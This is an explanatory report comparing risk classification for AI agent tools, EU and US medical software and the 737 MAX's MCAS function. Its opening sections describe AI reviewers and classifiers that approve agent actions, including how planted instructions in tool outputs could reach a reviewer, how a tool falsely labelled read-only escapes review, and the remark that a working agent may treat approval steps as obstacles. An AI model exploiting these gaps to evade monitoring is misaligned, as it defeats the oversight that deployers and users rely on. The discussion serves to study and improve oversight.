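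Many users deliberately write rules that let an agent run some commands without a prompt. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created such a rule for some shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command beginning with "python". A Python command can run almost any program, so this rule gives very different actions the same low tier.

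Users appear to judge more actively when they can see the whole task. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans presented for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. This may be partly because plans are more often wrong or incomplete, while most single commands are routine. But users can also judge a plan by whether it matches what they want, while judging a single command may require technical knowledge they don't have.

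IMDA gives users duties such as attending training, following usage policies and reporting problems, but holds the deploying organisation accountable for what the agent does. If a shop employee approves a fraudulent refund, the shop is still accountable. A programmer who runs a coding agent on a personal computer is both user and deployer, and has no employer to share the responsibility.

### A model that judges each call

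Models can rate tools before an agent uses them. Li and colleagues had models do this from the tools' names and descriptions alone. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) finds that such labels agree less with human judgement when the answer depends on code that the description leaves out. Coding agents now also use models while they work, to decide whether to involve a person in a particular call.

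Claude Code's auto mode is the clearest example. It is now the standard starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, though organisations with the settings for US health-privacy law still start with manual approval. Documentation from Anthropic sets out the order in which the software decides, with some exceptions:

1. The user's or organisation's own rules allow the call, block it or require a prompt.
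2. If no rule applies, Claude Code approves read-only actions and edits to files in the working folder.
3. Most other calls go to a second model, the classifier, which allows or blocks them.
4. After a block, Claude receives a reason and can try a safer approach. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, bring back manual prompts.

An organisation's settings can override the classifier. If an administrator has set a connector tool to ask for approval, and that setting reaches the session, the call goes straight to the user. The same happens if the tool's author has marked it as needing a person. Accepting this label from an unknown author carries little risk because a false one only adds a prompt, whereas a false `readOnlyHint` removes one.

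Anthropic supplies the classifier's default rules, and organisations describe in plain language which code repositories, websites and services they trust. Individual developers can add their own entries, and their exceptions can override some of the organisation's blocks. If an organisation wants a prohibition that developers can't override, it has to put it in the central permission settings, which apply before the classifier checks the call. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes this division of labour at Nuro, whose engineers block the most dangerous commands outright and leave the rest to the classifier.

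OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar arrangement in Codex. The agent works inside a sandbox that limits its access to files and the network. When it needs to do something outside those limits, a separate reviewer agent decides whether to allow it, in place of the user. Trębacz and colleagues separated the reviewer from the working agent because the working agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat an approval step as an obstacle. In their illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven.

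The two products give their judges different evidence. When Claude Code itself sends a call for review, the classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instructions and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the results that tools return. Anthropic removes the results so that hostile text in a file or web page can't influence the classifier directly. OpenAI's reviewer receives relevant tool outputs and can make its own read-only checks. It can therefore consider what the agent has just read, but instructions planted in those outputs may also reach it.

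In both products, some calls never reach the reviewer. According to OpenAI, Codex sends an MCP tool call for review only if the tool's annotations or configured approval mode require approval. A capable reviewer might well question why a request to look up an order contains a new email address. But the shop's lookup tool is labeled read-only, so the reviewer would probably never receive the call unless the shop had configured the tool to require approval.

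In tests published by the two companies, Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands, and Trębacz and colleagues' reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its task. Both companies have a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode deliver about 25% more code changes, but more productive teams may have adopted it sooner.

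Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI treats the model's approval as a guarantee. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and OpenAI tells customers to keep other protections in place. The vendor chooses the model and writes its default policy, but the deployer is responsible for deciding where to rely on the model.

### Governments and the law

Singapore's framework is more specific about responsibility than the other government documents. IMDA holds deployers accountable for their agents' actions and identifies tool providers as a separate group in the supply chain. Its risk factors include whether an agent can write as well as read, whether anyone can undo its changes, and whether it can reach sensitive data or outside systems. IMDA applies these factors to the agent's overall use and doesn't assign anyone to rate each tool. The framework is also voluntary.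 CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, a law firm's summary, describes it as a best-practice guide.

The United States has also taken a voluntary approach. In its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST promises guidelines, research on agent identity and support for industry-led standards. In an earlier write-up of ways to classify tools, NIST left organisations to develop schemes for their own needs and didn't say who in the supply chain should apply them.

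Binding rules mostly apply to something larger than a tool, such as an AI system. Liu and colleagues consider the European Union's AI Act the closest thing to a binding instrument, but note that it predates the widespread use of agents. An agent can still fall under the Act as an AI system. Stanford, for example, cites the Act's disclosure duties for agents that deal with the public. But the Act's risk categories apply to AI systems and their uses, and it doesn't require anyone to rate the individual functions an agent calls. Liu and colleagues also report that US guidance on the models banks use explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI.

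Without a legal rule, deployers have to get information about tools by agreement. IMDA advises them to settle obligations in contracts with outside providers, ask for disclosures and security features, and restrict the agent's access if the answers are inadequate. The shop could require its supplier to guarantee that the lookup tool only reads data and to give notice before changing the tool. If the tool came free from a public registry, the shop might find no supplier willing to sign such a contract, and would then have to test the tool itself or limit what the tool can reach.

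## Who classifies medical software, and who settles disputes?

Medical software is subject to binding rules of a kind that agent tools lack. In the European Union, a manufacturer rates its own product, an outside assessor may object, and a public authority settles any dispute. The manufacturer assigns two ratings, which people often confuse because both rise with the possible harm. The device's regulatory class determines who must review it before sale. The software safety class, from the international standard IEC 62304, determines how rigorously the manufacturer must develop and test the code.

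| | EU regulatory class | IEC 62304 software safety class |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | I, IIa, IIb and III, with III the most serious | A, B and C, with C the most serious |
| Main question | What does the manufacturer say the device is for? | What harm could follow if the software fails? |
| What it changes | Whether an outside assessor must review the device, and how closely | Which design, testing and documentation steps the developer must complete |
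| Who assigns it | The manufacturer | The manufacturer |
| Who can overrule it | A public authority | Nobody under the standard itself, though an assessor can object when reviewing the device |

The safety class and the regulatory class can change independently. For example, a hospital pump may deliver a painkiller at a flow rate set by software. COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026) explains that software driving a piece of hardware takes the hardware's regulatory class unless another rule puts it in a higher one. If the manufacturer redesigns the pump so that a software fault can no longer cause an overdose, the software's safety class may fall, but its regulatory class stays the same because the pump still has the same purpose.

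### The IEC 62304 decision

The current version of the standard dates from 2006, with an amendment in 2015. It takes the manufacturer through four steps:

1. Treat the software as class C until you have assigned another class.
2. Ask whether a software failure could contribute to a hazardous situation. If it couldn't, the software is class A.
3. If it could, assume that the failure happens. Take account of any safeguards outside the software, and ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is, the software is class A.
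4. If the risk is unacceptable, consider the worst injury that could result. The software is class B if that injury would not be serious, and class C if it could be serious or fatal.

A fault in the pump's software could deliver a fatal dose, so without other safeguards the software is class C. If the manufacturer adds a mechanical valve that limits the flow to a harmless rate, a software failure would no longer create an unacceptable risk, and the class drops to A. If the valve let through enough painkiller to make patients briefly dizzy, and the manufacturer considered that risk unacceptable, the class would be B. The manufacturer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it has some discretion at step 3.

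The standard sets the probability of a software failure at 1 because nobody can reliably estimate it. Engineers can't measure the failure rate of a bug nobody has found the way they can test a thousand valves and count how many stick. The assumption covers only the software, so the manufacturer can still estimate the probability of other events that must happen before a patient is harmed, such as a nurse missing an alarm. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy on medical device regulation, complains that manufacturers tend to overlook the accompanying explanation that the assumption is only for determining the safety class.

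A safeguard gets credit only if it is outside the software system being assessed. Hardware, a separate software system or a hospital procedure can qualify. A dose limit inside the pump's program doesn't, because the fault that causes the overdose might also disable the limit. By the same reasoning, the shop would get no credit for a spending cap written into the refund tool's code or for an instruction telling the model to keep refunds small, but it would get credit for a cap that the payment company enforces.

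The Johner Institute also finds the third step badly worded. The question is whether a software failure results in unacceptable risk, but manufacturers can't sell devices with unacceptable risks, so a literal reading would put all software in class A. In an earlier draft of a second edition, the question was whether the hazardous situation can lead to unacceptable risk once external safeguards are in place. The institute considers this an improvement but still unclear, because "can" and "risk" both refer to likelihood.

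That draft was abandoned around the end of 2021. Its successor would replace the three classes with two levels of rigour, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025). Level I would replace class A, and Level II would replace classes B and C. The draft drew just under 1,500 comments. In July 2026 the Johner Institute reported that the working group was preparing a second committee draft, and that publication might not come until 2029. German committee members have discussed letting manufacturers keep something like the B and C distinction within Level II, so the three classes may partly survive. For now, manufacturers can't use the draft in place of the published edition to show compliance, according to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026).

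### How Rule 11 sets the regulatory class

Rule 11 is the main rule for classifying software under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Before applying it, a manufacturer has to establish that its software is a medical device. The Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national regulators, says in its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025) that this depends entirely on the software's intended purpose, so the possible harm from a malfunction plays no part at this stage. A smartwatch app that alerts the user to irregular heartbeats is a medical device if its maker intends it to detect a heart condition, while a fitness app is not, even though both may read the same sensor.

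Under the Regulation, the intended purpose comes from the label, the instructions, the sales and promotional material and the clinical evaluation, so manufacturers can't define one purpose in one document and advertise a different one elsewhere. The Medical Device Coordination Group adds that clinical evidence must support every medical claim.

Harm comes in once the software counts as a device. Rule 11 then assigns a class as follows:

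| What the software is for | Class |
|---|---|
| Informing decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| The same, where a wrong decision may cause serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery | IIb |
| The same, where a wrong decision may cause death or irreversible deterioration | III |
| Monitoring processes in the body | IIa, or IIb for vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger |
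| Any other medical purpose | I |

Software can also fall under other rules, such as Rule 15, which puts software for contraception in class IIb. When several rules apply, the software gets the highest of the resulting classes.

With a few exceptions, the manufacturer of class I software declares that its product complies and puts it on the market. For class IIa and above, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, a private assessor that a member state designates and supervises. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and examines its technical documentation, checking more of the documentation for higher classes. The step from class I to IIa therefore matters more to a small software company than the step from IIa to IIb or from IIb to III.

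### When the manufacturer and the assessor disagree

If a notified body disagrees with the manufacturer's choice of class, the competent authority settles the dispute under Article 51 of the Regulation. This authority is the public regulator of medical devices in the country where the manufacturer has its registered office. If another country designated the notified body, the authority must consult that country's regulator before deciding. For example, if a German manufacturer disagreed with a Dutch notified body, the German authority would decide after consulting the Dutch one. The deciding authority reports its decision to the European Commission and the Medical Device Coordination Group.

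A member state can also ask the Commission to decide the class of a device or a whole category of devices. The decision applies across the EU, so a manufacturer can't get one answer in Germany and another in France. The group's guidance has less force, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Regulation.

A manufacturer that wrongly puts its software in class I, the lowest class, normally has no notified body, so nobody can start an Article 51 dispute with it. A competent authority can still investigate and intervene, but probably only once the product is on sale and something has drawn attention to it.

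### Does Rule 11 put too much software in the higher classes?

Critics and regulators largely agree that Rule 11 leaves very little medical software in class I. The law firm Gleiss Lutz writes that virtually none remains there. The Medical Device Coordination Group treats the first part of the rule as covering medical software generally, because almost all of it supplies information that someone uses to make a decision. For example, an app that analyses the stiffness of a person's arteries to help prevent disease is class IIa, even if it neither diagnoses nor treats anything.

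The dispute is over whether this is excessive. COCIR, a trade association for makers of medical imaging and health software, says the rule's ambiguities make the EU less attractive for launching new products. The case for the rule is that software can harm patients through the decisions it informs. A program that miscalculates a drug dose never touches the patient, but a doctor who trusts it may give the wrong amount, so the class depends on the consequences of a wrong decision. A higher class also requires an independent review before sale, the only one that software must pass. COCIR's members would save money if more software were in class I, though that doesn't make them wrong. Deciding how much software belongs there would take evidence on how often self-certified products have harmed patients, but most of the argument has been about the wording of the rule.

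The 2025 guidance did little to settle how medical software should be classified. Sobande (2025), in *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)*, found useful clarifications but no substantive changes. OpenRegulatory, a consultancy for medical software companies, noted that some consultants had welcomed a new class I example as a breakthrough, but it still considered the position on class I "a mess".

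In December 2025 the Commission proposed a new Rule 11. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, a Commission official said the aim was to match the class more closely to clinical risk. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would make class I the starting point, with these exceptions:

- Class III covers output for a critical situation that carries a risk of death or irreversible deterioration.
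- Class IIb covers output for a serious situation that carries a risk of serious deterioration or surgery, and output that drives a patient's care in a critical one.
- Class IIa covers output for a non-serious situation, output that drives care in a serious one, and output that only informs care in a critical or serious one.

COCIR argues that no software for a disease or condition could remain in class I, because every situation is critical, serious or non-serious and so falls under one of these exceptions. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* likewise concludes that almost all medical software would stay in class IIa or above.

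The Commission may have meant something narrower. Its proposed text resembles an older international scheme that separates software that diagnoses or treats a condition from software that drives or informs care. If "non-serious situation" in the last exception refers only to diagnosis and treatment, software that drives or informs care in a non-serious situation would be class I. But the proposed wording isn't explicitly limited that way, and under COCIR's reading the highest applicable class would apply.

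COCIR also objects that a manufacturer could affect its software's class by writing "inform" instead of "drive" in the statement of purpose. It would instead consider whether a health professional reviews the output before anyone acts on it. In its scheme, software for a critical situation would be class III without such oversight and class IIa with it, so a two-class reduction would depend on a person checking properly. COCIR says the oversight must be clinically meaningful and not a formality, but a doctor who approves a hundred correct results in a row may stop looking closely, as users of coding agents do.

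The proposal is still going through the EU's institutions, and the existing Rule 11 applies until Parliament and the national governments agree on a replacement. The Council of the EU's June progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), records broad support among national governments. They also welcomed better coordination between authorities on classification, though some saw problems with a proposed mechanism for disputes between manufacturers and notified bodies. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that Parliament's public health committee has since kept most of the Commission's text. The full Parliament was due to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

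### Finding a class in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does the work that Europe divides between notified bodies and national authorities. It has sorted most familiar types of device into classes I, II and III, so a firm usually starts by looking for its product in the FDA's public classification database. A maker of a blood-pressure monitor would find the product code DXN and a regulation that puts noninvasive blood-pressure measurement systems in class II.

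The class largely determines the route to market. Most class I devices need no review before sale. Class II devices usually need 510(k) clearance, for which the maker must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, which requires much more evidence of safety and effectiveness. A new device with no equivalent starts in class III by default, but its maker can ask the FDA to put it in a lower class through the De Novo process.

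A firm that can't tell which class its product belongs to, or doubts that it is a device, can ask the FDA. It can do so formally with a request under section 513(g) of the law. The firm describes the product and its purpose and pays a fee, and the FDA has 60 days to give its view of the class and the requirements that apply. The reply doesn't authorise the firm to sell the product. Firms can also meet informally with FDA staff, as the wearables company WHOOP did before its dispute with the agency became public.

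### The WHOOP dispute

In 2025 WHOOP added Blood Pressure Insights to its fitness band. The feature estimates users' blood pressure each morning from heart rate and blood-flow patterns recorded during sleep, after a single calibration with a cuff. WHOOP offered it without FDA clearance, on the basis that it was a wellness feature. US law excludes software from the definition of a device if its maker intends it to encourage a healthy lifestyle and it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease.

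WHOOP met FDA officials twice in May 2025 and explained its position in a letter on June 2. The officials were not persuaded, and WHOOP told them it would keep selling the feature. The FDA responded publicly on July 14 with its *Warning Letter* (2025), which said the feature was a medical device being sold without authorisation and threatened seizure, an injunction or fines.

The dispute was mainly over whose account of the feature's purpose should count. WHOOP stated in its disclaimers that the feature was not for diagnosis. The FDA replied that a product's design is also evidence of its intended use. The feature displayed a blood-pressure estimate on a green, yellow and orange gauge that indicated a target range. The agency considered such a measurement inherently tied to diagnosing high or low blood pressure. It had cleared other monitors as devices even though their labels never mentioned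 diagnosis. It also had evidence that some people were using WHOOP's feature to monitor their hypertension.

The FDA then argued that the feature would be too risky for its wellness policy even if the purpose were wellness. A falsely low reading could reassure someone with high blood pressure, who might then dismiss a high reading at the doctor's office as nerves. This could delay or prevent treatment, raising the risk of a stroke or heart attack. Under the European guidance, this sort of harm would not affect whether software is a device, but the FDA used it as a second, independent ground.

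WHOOP replied publicly that it had built "a wellness feature, not a medical device", comparable to tracking a user's breathing rate, and that the FDA had not questioned the feature's accuracy. Morning Chalk Up's *WHOOP CEO Defends Blood Pressure Insights Despite FDA Warning* (2025) quotes an interview in which the chief executive, Will Ahmed, complained that the agency allowed wellness uses for other bodily measurements but not for blood pressure. In August the company refused to switch the feature off, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025).

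Outside lawyers saw arguments for both sides. *Blood Pressure Rising* (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, 2025) called the letter aggressive and noted that the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy, had told Congress only weeks earlier that he wanted every American to use a wearable. But the ordinary route was open to WHOOP. Orrick's *Will FDA’s Warning Letter to WHOOP Put a Chill on Wearables?* (2025) points out that a rival cuffless monitor, Aktiia's Hilo, obtained 510(k) clearance that same July.

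In September the FDA repeated its position in a safety notice about blood-pressure devices in general, but it changed its policy on January 6, 2026. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that noninvasive products that estimate blood pressure can now qualify as wellness products if they are intended solely for wellness. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) lists further conditions, including that the product must not endanger users or substitute for an FDA-authorised device.

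The case ended on June 17, 2026. FDA's *Closeout Letter* (2026) says the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against WHOOP, given the new guidance and the changes to the feature and its labelling. The decision covers only the modified version. It also leaves open whether the feature is a device, because under the wellness policy the FDA doesn't examine that question for low-risk products. Fierce Biotech's *FDA drops blood pressure device enforcement against Whoop* calls the January change a reversal, which is fair as a description of the policy. But the FDA never said its reading of the original product was wrong, and WHOOP had to change the product to close the case.

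Neither side proved whether the original estimates were safe to rely on. A falsely low reading is just as dangerous under the new policy, although WHOOP's changes may have made users less likely to act on one. The dispute ended 11 months after the warning letter, after the regulator had changed its classification policy and WHOOP had changed its product.

### What carries over to agent tools

Like a manufacturer's statement of purpose, an MCP tool's description and annotations are the maker's own words, and they can determine how much scrutiny the product gets. Medical regulators limit this by looking at other evidence, including advertising in Europe and the design in the United States. A directory could do the same for the shop's lookup tool. Its author calls it read-only, but its input schema includes an email address field, and there is no obvious reason for a tool that only finds orders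 by number to need one. The field is evidence of what the tool does, much as the coloured gauge was for WHOOP's feature.

However, purpose is a weaker guide for tools than for medical devices. A device comes with instructions, and its maker can often say who will use it and how. An agent may use a tool for something the tool's author never considered, and an attacker may steer the agent into doing so. The stated purpose can therefore set a tool's initial tier, but it can't show that a lower tier is safe.

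Article 51 names an authority that must decide each dispute. The two developers who asked about `openWorldHint` on OpenAI's forum got conflicting advice, and neither could appeal to anyone outside the company. OpenAI and Anthropic can each overrule a tool's author within their own directories, but the same tool could have different labels in the two, and no one can overrule the author of a tool that appears in neither.

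A dispute process for tools modeled on Article 51 would have the same gap. When a manufacturer wrongly declares a device class I, there is no notified body to contradict it. Similarly, Codex's reviewer may never see a call to a tool labeled read-only. The process would need to let someone other than the tool's author or the directory start a dispute, such as a shop owner who notices that a customer's email address changed after a lookup.

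## Who sets aircraft software levels, and what failed in the 737 MAX?

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner design before airlines can carry passengers in it, so an aircraft maker can't avoid outside review by giving its own product a low rating, as a maker of medical software sometimes can. But the manufacturer rates how dangerous each failure would be, and the FAA lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve work on the agency's behalf, a practice called delegation. Boeing took a 737 MAX function called MCAS through this process and rated the danger of its failure too low. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

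### From a possible failure to a software level

The process has five steps:

1. The manufacturer's engineers list the aircraft's functions and the ways each could fail, such as stopping or acting when it shouldn't. This study is a functional hazard assessment, the aircraft industry's form of hazard analysis.
2. They rate the effect of each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic.
3. The severity sets a limit on how often the failure may happen. The engineers must show that the design, including its sensors and wiring, stays within that limit.
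4. The severity also sets the development assurance level (DAL).
5. The software team, often at a supplier, meets the objectives that the standard DO-178C lists for that level.

| Severity | Effect of the failure | Highest allowed probability per flight hour | Usual DAL | DO-178C objectives | Of these, objectives needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 | 30 |
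| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, or possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | 5 |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | 2 |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E | 0 | 0 |

An objective is a result for which the team must have evidence. At level C, for example, tests must run every statement in the code. At level B, they must also produce every outcome of each decision, and at level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. The number of objectives increases most from level D to level C. Level A has only nine more objectives than level C, but 25 more that someone other than the developer must check.

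The probability limits suit hardware such as sensors. Like IEC 62304, DO-178C does not estimate how often software will fail and relies instead on disciplined development. Most of its objectives concern whether the code meets its requirements, so even level A code can be dangerous if a requirement is wrong.

A catastrophic rating also restricts the design, because no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, however rare the fault is. Lower ratings have no such ban, so a design can depend on one sensor if a failure is unlikely enough.

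The engineers have to assess both the whole aircraft and its separate systems. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes how Boeing does both sets of assessments from the top down and checks them from the bottom up by analyzing single and multiple failures. Boeing wrote the document explaining this arrangement only after both crashes, following a meeting in September 2019.

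### What the FAA delegated

US law allows the FAA to delegate examinations, tests and approvals to qualified private parties. The FAA authorised a unit within Boeing to do some of this work under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization. Some employees in that unit, known as authorised representatives, decided on the FAA's behalf whether parts of the design met the rules. The FAA oversaw the unit and chose which approvals to keep for itself.

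After the crashes, the FAA asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review how it had approved the aircraft's flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reported about 1,500 people in Boeing's unit and 45 in the FAA office that oversaw it. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and the office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme.

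The FAA first delegated acceptance of about 40% of the project's certification plans, which set out how Boeing would show that each part met the rules. It delegated more as work progressed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, says the total had reached 79 of 91 plans by November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the plane. The report describes this as nearly 90% of the FAA's certification tasks, but 87% is the share of plans. Because plans differ in size, the share of the work could be higher or lower.

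### The first version of MCAS

Boeing began the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. It mounted larger engines further forward and higher than on the previous 737. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). In a steep, high-speed test turn, pilots felt the resistance in the control column slacken, where FAA rules require a smooth response.

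Boeing considered small metal vanes on the wings, but they didn't solve the problem, so it turned to software. The software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the first version of MCAS could act only at high speed and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. Boeing had already built a version for a US Air Force tanker that used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the control column. Partly because of the tanker version, Boeing's engineers didn't consider MCAS new.

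### How Boeing rated an MCAS failure

Boeing rated the different ways MCAS could fail separately. It rated a failure to activate when needed as minor. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, records that Boeing rated unwanted activation as major in normal flight and hazardous in the steep test turn. Boeing never used the catastrophic rating for MCAS.

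The ratings for unwanted activation depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise a runaway stabilizer, a fault they had trained for, and respond correctly within four seconds. That figure came from FAA guidance for test flights, which often allows one second to recognise a fault and three to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

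The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the four seconds. Test pilots know which fault is coming and how to respond, but airline pilots on an ordinary flight aren't expecting one. In a NASA study, working airline pilots took substantially longer than the guidance allows, even when they expected the event. The three-second allowance dates back to at least 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if it was under one second, so Boeing could use the standard figure without justifying it.

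Boeing also had its own contrary evidence. In simulator sessions that it discussed in November 2012, one test pilot countered a runaway stabilizer in about four seconds with help from a colleague. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer then asked whether Boeing should raise the rating to catastrophic, on the assumption that some pilots would be too slow. Two pilots are too few to show how often that would happen, but the one failure was a good reason to test more.

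Boeing kept the hazardous rating. It recorded the slow response in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorised representatives worked on the documents or received copies. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that any of these representatives told the FAA, and no rule specifically required them to.

### How the rating allowed a single sensor

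With a catastrophic rating, Boeing could not have let MCAS depend on one sensor. With a hazardous rating, it had to show only that the failure would happen less than once in 10 million flight hours. Its safety assessment got there by multiplying two probabilities. Boeing put the chance of an airliner being in such an unusual manoeuvre at 1 in 1,000, so the system's own failure rate could be much higher than the limit:

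1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

A system that failed once in 10,000 flight hours would therefore pass. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the 1-in-1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests, and that using it in this calculation was not standard industry practice.

The calculation also covered the wrong situation, a steep turn. A sensor that wrongly reported a high angle of attack could activate MCAS during an ordinary climb. Boeing rated that case only as major, for which the usual probability limit is 100 times looser.

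In December 2015 a Boeing engineer who was also an authorised representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor. Boeing left the design unchanged. These sensors sit on the outside of the aircraft, where birds and airport equipment can damage them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a CNN count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment. The count omits hours flown, so it doesn't give a failure rate, but it shows that the fault was familiar.

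A stricter DAL alone would probably not have prevented the crashes. When MCAS received a high reading, it pushed the nose down, as its requirements specified. More thorough testing against those requirements could have confirmed that it met them. The catastrophic rating would have mattered mainly by forcing Boeing to change the requirements and add a second sensor.

### How Boeing described MCAS

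Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to move to the MAX without simulator training, which would have taken airlines time and money. In May 2013, employees met to discuss how MCAS might affect that goal. In the minutes, they warned that emphasising a new function could bring "greater certification and training impact". An entry in a company database read, "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost".

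The group decided to use the name MCAS only inside Boeing and to describe the function to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an existing system that also moved the stabilizer. They asked an authorised representative, whose job was to protect the FAA's interests, whether the plan was acceptable, and the representative agreed to it.

Boeing denies hiding anything. In a September 2020 letter to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, it wrote that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS by name, and had called it "new". The committee accepts that Boeing disclosed MCAS and that MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system. No senior executives attended the 2013 meeting. The documents show that employees chose how to describe MCAS based on how the description would affect certification, training and cost, but not that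 Boeing concealed the existence of MCAS.

The description mattered because regulators decide what to examine partly by how new a feature is. The FAA and Boeing wrote 88 issue papers, which they use to settle unusual questions about a design, but none was specifically about MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that MCAS should have counted as novel because it differed considerably from the tanker version and used the stabilizer in a way regulators had not anticipated when they wrote the rules. The review team thought an issue paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise or lower the nose.

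Boeing also left MCAS out of its human-factors review. Nobody designed a test of how ordinary crews would cope with it.

### The 2016 redesign

During flight tests, Boeing found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. On March 30, 2016, the project's leaders approved a version of MCAS that could act at low speeds and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far as before.

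This made the assumption about pilots much more important. At 0.27 degrees per second, the first version reached its limit in just over two seconds, so the stabilizer would move no further if a pilot took ten seconds to respond to one activation than if the pilot took four. The new version could keep moving the stabilizer for about nine seconds, so it would move more than twice as far with the slower response.

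Boeing didn't redo the safety assessment when it added low-speed operation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the assessment still covered an earlier version of the requirements, and the team saw no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of any later version, including the one the FAA certified. Boeing had decided that high-speed flight was the critical case and that adding low speeds therefore required no update. A given stabilizer movement does have a stronger effect at high speed, but Boeing didn't account for how much further the stabilizer could now move.

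The bottom-up analysis missed the problem because Boeing examined only the worst combination of angle-of-attack sensor failures, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. Boeing had already classed that combination as catastrophic, so it saw no need to update the analysis when it added MCAS. Nobody used the analysis to check what one false reading could do by itself, even though a single false reading was much more likely than the combination.

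Engineers discussed some of the danger informally. In June 2016 a test pilot reported that MCAS kept undoing his attempts to trim the aircraft, which means setting the stabilizer so that the pilot doesn't have to keep pulling on the column. One engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which was wrong. Another engineer wrote that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up badly out of trim, but didn't consider this a safety issue.

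A meeting on June 22 concluded that there was "No need to redesign". Boeing reasoned that pilots would restore the trim after each activation, so several activations would be no worse than one. It later acknowledged to the FAA that the reasoning was not in the formal certification records.

### What the FAA knew

Hours after Boeing's leaders approved the redesign, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. An FAA official agreed, unaware of the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether the pilot knew about it.

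Boeing says it repeatedly told the FAA that MCAS could now act at low speed, and that FAA staff saw it do so on test flights. According to Courthouse News, the Transportation Department's Inspector General found that FAA flight-test employees knew about the changes, but certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training said they did not.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that FAA engineers could not have learned from Boeing's formal submissions which sensors MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer. Boeing spread its description of MCAS over several documents, many of them revisions of documents for the previous 737. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design. Important assumptions behind the ratings appeared only in Boeing's internal documents.

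The FAA at first kept the authority to approve two safety assessments that covered MCAS. It delegated approval of one to Boeing in December 2016. In January 2017 it rejected a draft of the other because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. The FAA certified the aircraft in March.

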